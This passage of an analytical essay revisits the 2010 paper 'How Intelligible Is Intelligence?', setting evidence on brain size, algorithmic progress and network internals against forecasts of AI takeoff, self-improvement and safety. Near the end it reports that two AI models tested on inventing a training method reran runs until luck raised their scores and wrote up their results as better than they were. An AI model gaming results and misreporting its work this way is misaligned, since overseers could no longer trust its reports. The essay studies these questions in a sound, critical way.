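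"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" cites three findings that larger brains are associated with greater intelligence. The one for humans comes from a 2005 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel, which found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and intelligence. Squaring that correlation shows that brain volume accounts for about 11% of the variance in intelligence.

Later estimates are lower. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variance. It also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the figure somewhat. A single sample of 18,426 people, which *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* discusses, gave 0.276. On the 2022 estimate, someone whose brain is one standard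 deviation larger than average should score about 3.6 IQ points above average. The same review adds that men and women differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size.

The evidence from rats is a 1993 study by Britt Anderson, which linked brain size to a general factor in the animals' performance. For the comparison "across species", the paper relies on a 2007 study by Robert Deaner and colleagues that covered only non-human primates. The result has held up within primates. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, the best predictors of ability are absolute brain size and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

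The link between absolute brain size and cognitive ability does not hold outside primates. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports on a task in which an animal must reach food through the open end of a clear tube instead of grabbing at it through the side. Chimpanzees and ravens both succeeded every time, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times larger. Jackdaws did better than gorillas and bonobos, whose brains are 70 to 94 times larger than a jackdaw's. In birds, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, rates of innovation and tool use follow brain size relative to body size rather than absolute size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains and poor cognitive skills.

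Neuron count might explain this better than brain volume. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size. If neuron counts predict ability across birds and mammals, that would be better evidence for intelligibility than anything in the 2010 paper.

Even a strong correlation between brain size and intelligence within a species would be compatible with a mind made of special-purpose tools, since such a mind could also improve if every tool got bigger. The phone book comparison is about acquiring new tools, and brain size within a species provides little evidence about that.

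### Evolving intelligence more than once

Complex learning evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so Salamon and colleagues conclude that complex learning is relatively easy to evolve from such an animal. This argument is better than the one from brain size because it involves several independent trials. But the trials are evidence only about complex learning, since only one of these lineages went on to build computers.

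They caution that the flatworm's nervous system might have needed a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most planets with life. Nobody would be around on those planets to notice, so the fact that it happened here doesn't show that it was likely. This is an observation selection effect, often called an anthropic effect. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the trials after the flatworm in the same way, because humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows.

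The caveat comes from a 1998 manuscript by Robin Hanson, which builds on a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out the argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than that, it's odd that humans took so long. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence between two unrelated processes. But if it usually takes far longer, then on the few planets where it evolves at all, it will tend to evolve late. Carter concluded that human evolution must have included at least one "hard step" that was unlikely to happen in the time available.

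The more hard steps there are, the later the last one is likely to happen. Given that n equally hard steps all happen before time runs out, the chance that they are finished within a fraction f of the available time is fⁿ. With two steps, there's a 25% chance of finishing by the halfway point, but with five it is only 3%. This is why Carter allowed only one or two. According to newer models, the biosphere has only another 1 to 1.9 billion years left, which would mean humans arrived 70–80% of the way through. The chance of finishing five steps by the 75% mark is 24%, so longer lists of steps became plausible.

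Mills and colleagues propose a testable alternative to Carter's model, with no hard steps, though they don't claim to have disproved his. In their view, early Earth couldn't support complex cells or animals, and each appeared after the environment had changed enough to allow it. Humans appeared late because those changes were slow. If they are right, the caveat in the 2010 paper is much weaker. However, showing that intelligence was likely to evolve wouldn't show that it is simple, since evolution could have accumulated many tricks over billions of years.

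### Human abilities, culture and AI to 2010

Human abilities are uneven. People see and navigate easily but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors never needed. They manage by reusing older skills, for example by picturing an abstract problem. Salamon and colleagues conclude from this that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones, and that many different sets of specific abilities can approximate general intelligence. The first conclusion favours the view of intelligence as a Swiss army knife. The second suggests that the exact tools don't matter much, which would make AI easier to build. AI's abilities are also uneven, but in different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe a mix of superhuman and subhuman capacities that doesn't fit on a single scale from less to more intelligent.

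The paper treats the evidence from culture as evenly balanced. The scientific method and market economics are simple ideas that made whole communities more capable, but so did an accumulation of particular technologies such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. This sorting is debatable, because numerals help with almost any problem involving quantities and could just as well be grouped with the scientific method and market economics.

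*How Intelligible Is Intelligence?* gives one example for each side from AI's record up to 2010. Its example of a general method is Bayesian networks, the diagrams of causes and effects that appeared in the 2009 paper, and its example of a special-case trick is PageRank, Google's way of ranking web pages by the links between them. Two hand-picked examples can't show which kind of progress mattered more.

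### AI's record since 2010

There is now at least one attempt to measure this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much less computing power language models need for the same performance because of better methods. At the scale of 2023's models, the total saving from the methods it covers is about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Saving | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer | 352× | 72% |
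| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

Two general ideas account for nearly all of the gain, which is roughly what McCarthy would have expected. But the large figures are extrapolations, and in small models all the improvements together gave only about an 8-fold gain. The ideas became valuable when people had enough hardware to use them.

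The evidence from inside trained networks is more favourable to the Swiss army knife view. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 in one step. They found neurons that each respond to a rough pattern, such as a subtraction whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the chances of the answers that fit. Each clue is weak, but together they pick out 158. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the answers right, and 91% of the most important ones matched a recognisable rule of thumb. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they didn't find the procedure that children learn at school.

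Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found something similar in physics. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted them accurately, then trained it briefly to output the forces on the planets. The forces it output followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which was different for each sample of solar systems.

That result depended on how they had set up the network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave it positions as continuous numbers instead of 7,000 unrelated bins, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't compound, and restricted it to the most recent positions. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long history, and represented Newton's forces when it had a short one. None of these changes contains the law of gravity, so simple, general choices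 were enough to get a simple law out, though it helped that the researchers knew which law they wanted.

Sometimes the difference is due to chance. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small networks to sort lists of 16 numbers. The networks learned one of two methods, depending on their random starting weights. Both worked on lists of 16, but only the more complex method worked on longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number, the simpler method carried over better. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that the variety of the training data determines whether a network memorises its examples or learns a general rule.

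There is also evidence that networks can contain simple, shared structure even when their weights look like unrelated numbers. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compared six language models from four families and found that each one handles subject-verb agreement along a single direction in its internal activity. Reversing that direction made the models write singular verbs for plural subjects and vice versa. In a simpler task, three networks with almost entirely different weights each relied on a three-dimensional core that carried the same information.

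These studies cover narrow tasks, and several use tiny networks, so they can't show what a whole mind looks like inside. But they suggest that McCarthy and the psychologists could both be partly right, because a short, general learning algorithm can produce a network that uses many special-case tricks and sometimes real algorithms as well.

Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" suggests that methods for designing AI may be relatively intelligible, and called the case for this "extremely preliminary". They hoped for better evidence from research on animal intelligence, on how much different cultural innovations had helped, and on practical approximations to universal induction.

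## What intelligibility implies for takeoff

Salamon and colleagues cared about the intelligibility of intelligence because it seemed to tie several unknowns together. A forecaster with a good estimate of it could say something about how AI will arrive, how fast it will grow afterwards and whether people can make it safe. They listed six consequences of high intelligibility and a shorter set of opposites:

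| | If intelligence is highly intelligible | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| How human-level AI arrives | A conceptual breakthrough | Gradual additions of hardware or special-case tricks |
| Warning beforehand | Not much | Not stated, but gradual progress would give some |
| AI from neuroscience | Brain-inspired AI comes before whole brain emulation | Developers copy heuristics from the brain |
| Superhuman AI's skill at designing AI | Much greater than people's | Not stated |
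| Growth past the human level | Rather sudden | Gradual |
| Safety | People can build transparent, demonstrably safe systems | Black boxes, too complicated for proofs or advance control |

The list comes with almost no argument, but most of the reasoning is easy to fill in. If AI lacks only one compact theory, it will stay well short of human level until someone finds that theory, and one person working alone can do that. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he published special relativity in 1905, and nobody could have predicted the date by extrapolating a trend. If intelligence instead needs thousands of separate tricks, each one adds a little, and observers can watch machines acquire abilities one at a time.

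A whole brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Making one takes a lot of scanning and computing power but little understanding. If the brain works on a few principles, neuroscientists should recognise them well before anyone can scan and simulate about 10¹¹ neurons, and engineers could use them straight away. Without such principles, developers would have to copy the brain's heuristics piece by piece. They could also repeat evolution's search for a good brain design, but Salamon and colleagues thought this would take too much computation.

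The case for sudden growth depends on AI's skill at designing AI. A better theory of learning would improve everything an AI does, including its search for the next improvement, whereas a better trick for recognising faces would help only with faces. So a superhuman AI would gain more from research if deep theories remain to be found.

Intelligibility makes takeoff faster, but it also makes safety more tractable. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can calculate the load it will carry before it opens, and a theory of intelligence might allow similar calculations about an AI. People who expect an abrupt takeoff usually worry more about it, but on this reasoning they should also be more hopeful about proofs of safety. A gradual takeoff would allow more time but no proofs. The worst combination is an abrupt takeoff by a system that nobody understands, which looks unlikely given the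 list.

### Where the list comes apart

The AI of 2026 has features from both columns. Much of the progress came from a few general ideas, but developers have also added enormous amounts of hardware, and the resulting systems are mostly black boxes. This combination is possible because sudden progress requires only a short learning algorithm that works, and developers found one without having what demonstrable safety requires, which is either a theory of what the algorithm will produce or a finished mind that people can read.

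Breakthroughs also depended on more hardware, so the two were not alternatives. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 3,360-fold efficiency gain to better methods, but about three-quarters of that gain, measured on a log scale, appears only with far more hardware. The share of progress that comes from algorithms therefore depends on the size of the models being measured.

Data complicates the split further. According to *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), advances in method and data often went together. AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, came with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and transformers came with text from the web. Each of these advances took many smaller results and dead ends, so what looks like a breakthrough from a distance probably looked more like accumulation to the people doing the work.

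This weakens the prediction of little warning. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and companies then spent years scaling it up in public view. McCarthy's recipe allowed for something like this, since his ".3 Manhattan Projects" came after the conceptual breakthroughs. But people can have plenty of warning and still not know how far AI has advanced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

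The most important thing missing from the low-intelligibility column is training. Like evolution, training searches for a good design, but it is much more efficient. Evolution depends on useful mutations arising, while training adjusts all of a network's weights together in whatever direction reduces its errors. This gives developers a capable system that they neither understand nor copied from a brain. Neural networks borrowed loosely from neuroscience and arrived before whole brain emulation, as the high-intelligibility column predicts, but nobody had to "see why the brain works" first.

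The claim that a simple theory gives superhuman AI a large advantage in design also has a problem, because people can complete a simple theory and leave little to improve. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, takes about 19 million. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparisons can average fewer than about 18.5 million, so even a superintelligence could save only another 2% or 3%. If intelligence is like sorting, people might find most of the theory themselves, and later growth would depend on hardware. Sudden growth needs a theory that is simple enough to improve everything at once but deep enough that people leave most of it undiscovered. Salamon and colleagues don't argue that the theory would be that deep.

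### Content, architecture and returns

Hanson rejected the idea that a few principles matter so much. In posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in 2008, he argued that a mind's ability comes mostly from content, the knowledge and skills it has accumulated, and less from architecture, the general design that puts the content to use. He admired Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering it one piece at a time. He also asked readers to imagine twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness. Together they would make it about a million times as effective (2²⁰), which Hanson thought was still nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world.

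Hanson was right that capable AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge. But Cyc was a poor guide to how machines would acquire it, because one general kind of network learned it from text. The 3,360-fold saving equals nearly twelve of Hanson's doublings, and more than eight of those came from a single change of architecture. This looks closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's, although the gains went to the whole industry rather than to a single project.

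In 2013 Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much further improvement does the extra intelligence buy? In a simple version, each unit of improvement leads to k more units in the next round. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the AI ends up with twice the original improvement, and if k is 0.9, it ends up with ten times as much. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

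Whether k is above 1 is a better question than whether intelligence is intelligible, because it applies to any source of improvement. A bag of tricks could have a k above 1 if each trick made the next few easier to find, and an elegant theory could have a k below 1 if it stopped yielding improvements. The speed of takeoff also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If each round takes a year of experiments, even a k somewhat above 1 gives growth that many people would call gradual.

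Salamon had already stopped relying on intelligibility by then. In January 2011, three months after the Munich conference, she and Bostrom gave four reasons in *The Intelligence Explosion* to expect a fairly rapid transition, all of which would apply to an AI that nobody understands: the speed of software minds, the ease of copying them, the ease of editing and testing them, and Good's idea of machines designing better machines.

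Salamon and Bostrom also said that the case doesn't depend on Moore's law continuing or on any particular date, so it doesn't rely on The Uncertain Future. In the 2010 paper, Salamon and colleagues had found that the evidence "weakly" favoured an abrupt takeoff. Salamon and Bostrom were more confident, writing that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid one "appears comparatively small".

One part of the 2010 paper survived. Salamon and Bostrom note that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation, over a few million years, separated humans from the ancestor they share with the great apes. They cite this and figures on economic growth as precedents for rapid change. Early humans needed about a million years to add enough output to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the modern world economy adds that much every ninety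 minutes.

The last comparison exaggerates the speed-up. A large economy adds any fixed amount sooner than a small one, even if both grow by the same percentage a year. Growth rates have also risen, but by much less than the drop from two centuries to ninety minutes suggests.

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon developed the abstract into a book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Like the 2009 paper, the chapter starts from the claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI this century.

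### How good AI is at AI research

Researchers can now partly measure AI's skill at designing AI, which they could only speculate about in 2010. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define "research taste" as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They gave each AI model the problem and tested only the other two skills.

The eight tasks included choosing data to train a small language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding model, the same one every time, carried it out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model had a multiplier of 2.

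GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Those numbers look like the start of an abrupt takeoff, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign of acceleration when they ignored speed and compared only the final scores. On that measure, performance had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models are reaching good results much faster, but their final results aren't improving to the same degree. The tasks also came with a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

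They also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' official solutions by novelty. Many followed a standard recipe or combined published methods, and some changed the structure of a published method, but none contained a new component. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may have given nobody much reason to.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test that does require invention. The research group Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would match the technique's gains. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the budget of a TasteVal attempt, and no internet access.

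GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still couldn't fully match it, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

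This evidence covers only one technique and two models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. By October 2026, AI was better than strong human researchers at combining known methods efficiently, but much worse at producing new ones.

In their 2010 paper, Salamon and colleagues expected AI to have a large advantage as a designer if intelligence follows from deep principles, and expected gradual development if it is a collection of tricks. But AI is currently best at finding and combining tricks. If a great many small improvements are enough, AI could speed up its own development even if intelligence isn't very intelligible.

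### Whether the loop sustains itself

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to Yudkowsky's question, using an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In this model, AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on a general capability index raises research effort by more than about 15%, or by a factor of about 4.7 (e^1.54) over ten points. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a rate of about 9% per point, a factor of only 2.5 over ten points, so progress would not sustain itself. In the simple formula above, k would be below 1.

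That estimate left out research taste. With taste added at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the loop sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI directs all the experiments and no money goes to human researchers. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

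Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the AI Futures Project's model, where it moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculations assume that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on tasks that need only one chip. The shift in date also assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems at the same rate, which TasteVal doesn't test.

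Other limits could slow the loop even if AI overcomes its current weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions computing power, data from real-world experiments, and bottlenecks nobody has noticed because they aren't slowing anything yet. The possibility of unnoticed bottlenecks is hard to argue against but also hard to include in a forecast.

### Safety without understanding

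The hopeful item on the 2010 list was that people might understand intelligence well enough to build demonstrably safe systems. If AI research speeds up, AI may have to do much of that work too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Safety proposals take longer to score than training runs, so AI's skill at safety research could fall behind its skill at making AI more capable.

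Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares still think intelligence can be understood. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* answers "Probably". It gives modest examples of what researchers have worked out: how a small network does addition, and why AIs sometimes say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 (they treat the numbers as dates).

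*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* gives the longer argument. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes, and much the same brains later invented nuclear reactors without growing a special region for it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there must be some underlying regularity to understand. This is close to the 2010 argument that general intelligence requires pervasive regularities in the world, and it has the same weakness. The regularity might be a simple way of learning that produces something complicated and disorderly in each brain.

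They accept something like this for language models, which might stay hard to understand even after decades of study. But they reply that one messy mind doesn't show that every mind has to be messy. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was better than any human at chess, and its programmers could explain every part of it. It is a fair example of a transparent superhuman system, but it could only play chess, and the strongest chess programs now use trained neural networks.

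Salamon and colleagues used intelligibility to forecast how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that people could eventually solve the alignment problem (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) if they stopped racing to build superintelligence first. They say their case that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on intelligibility, because an AI that nobody could ever understand could still kill everyone.
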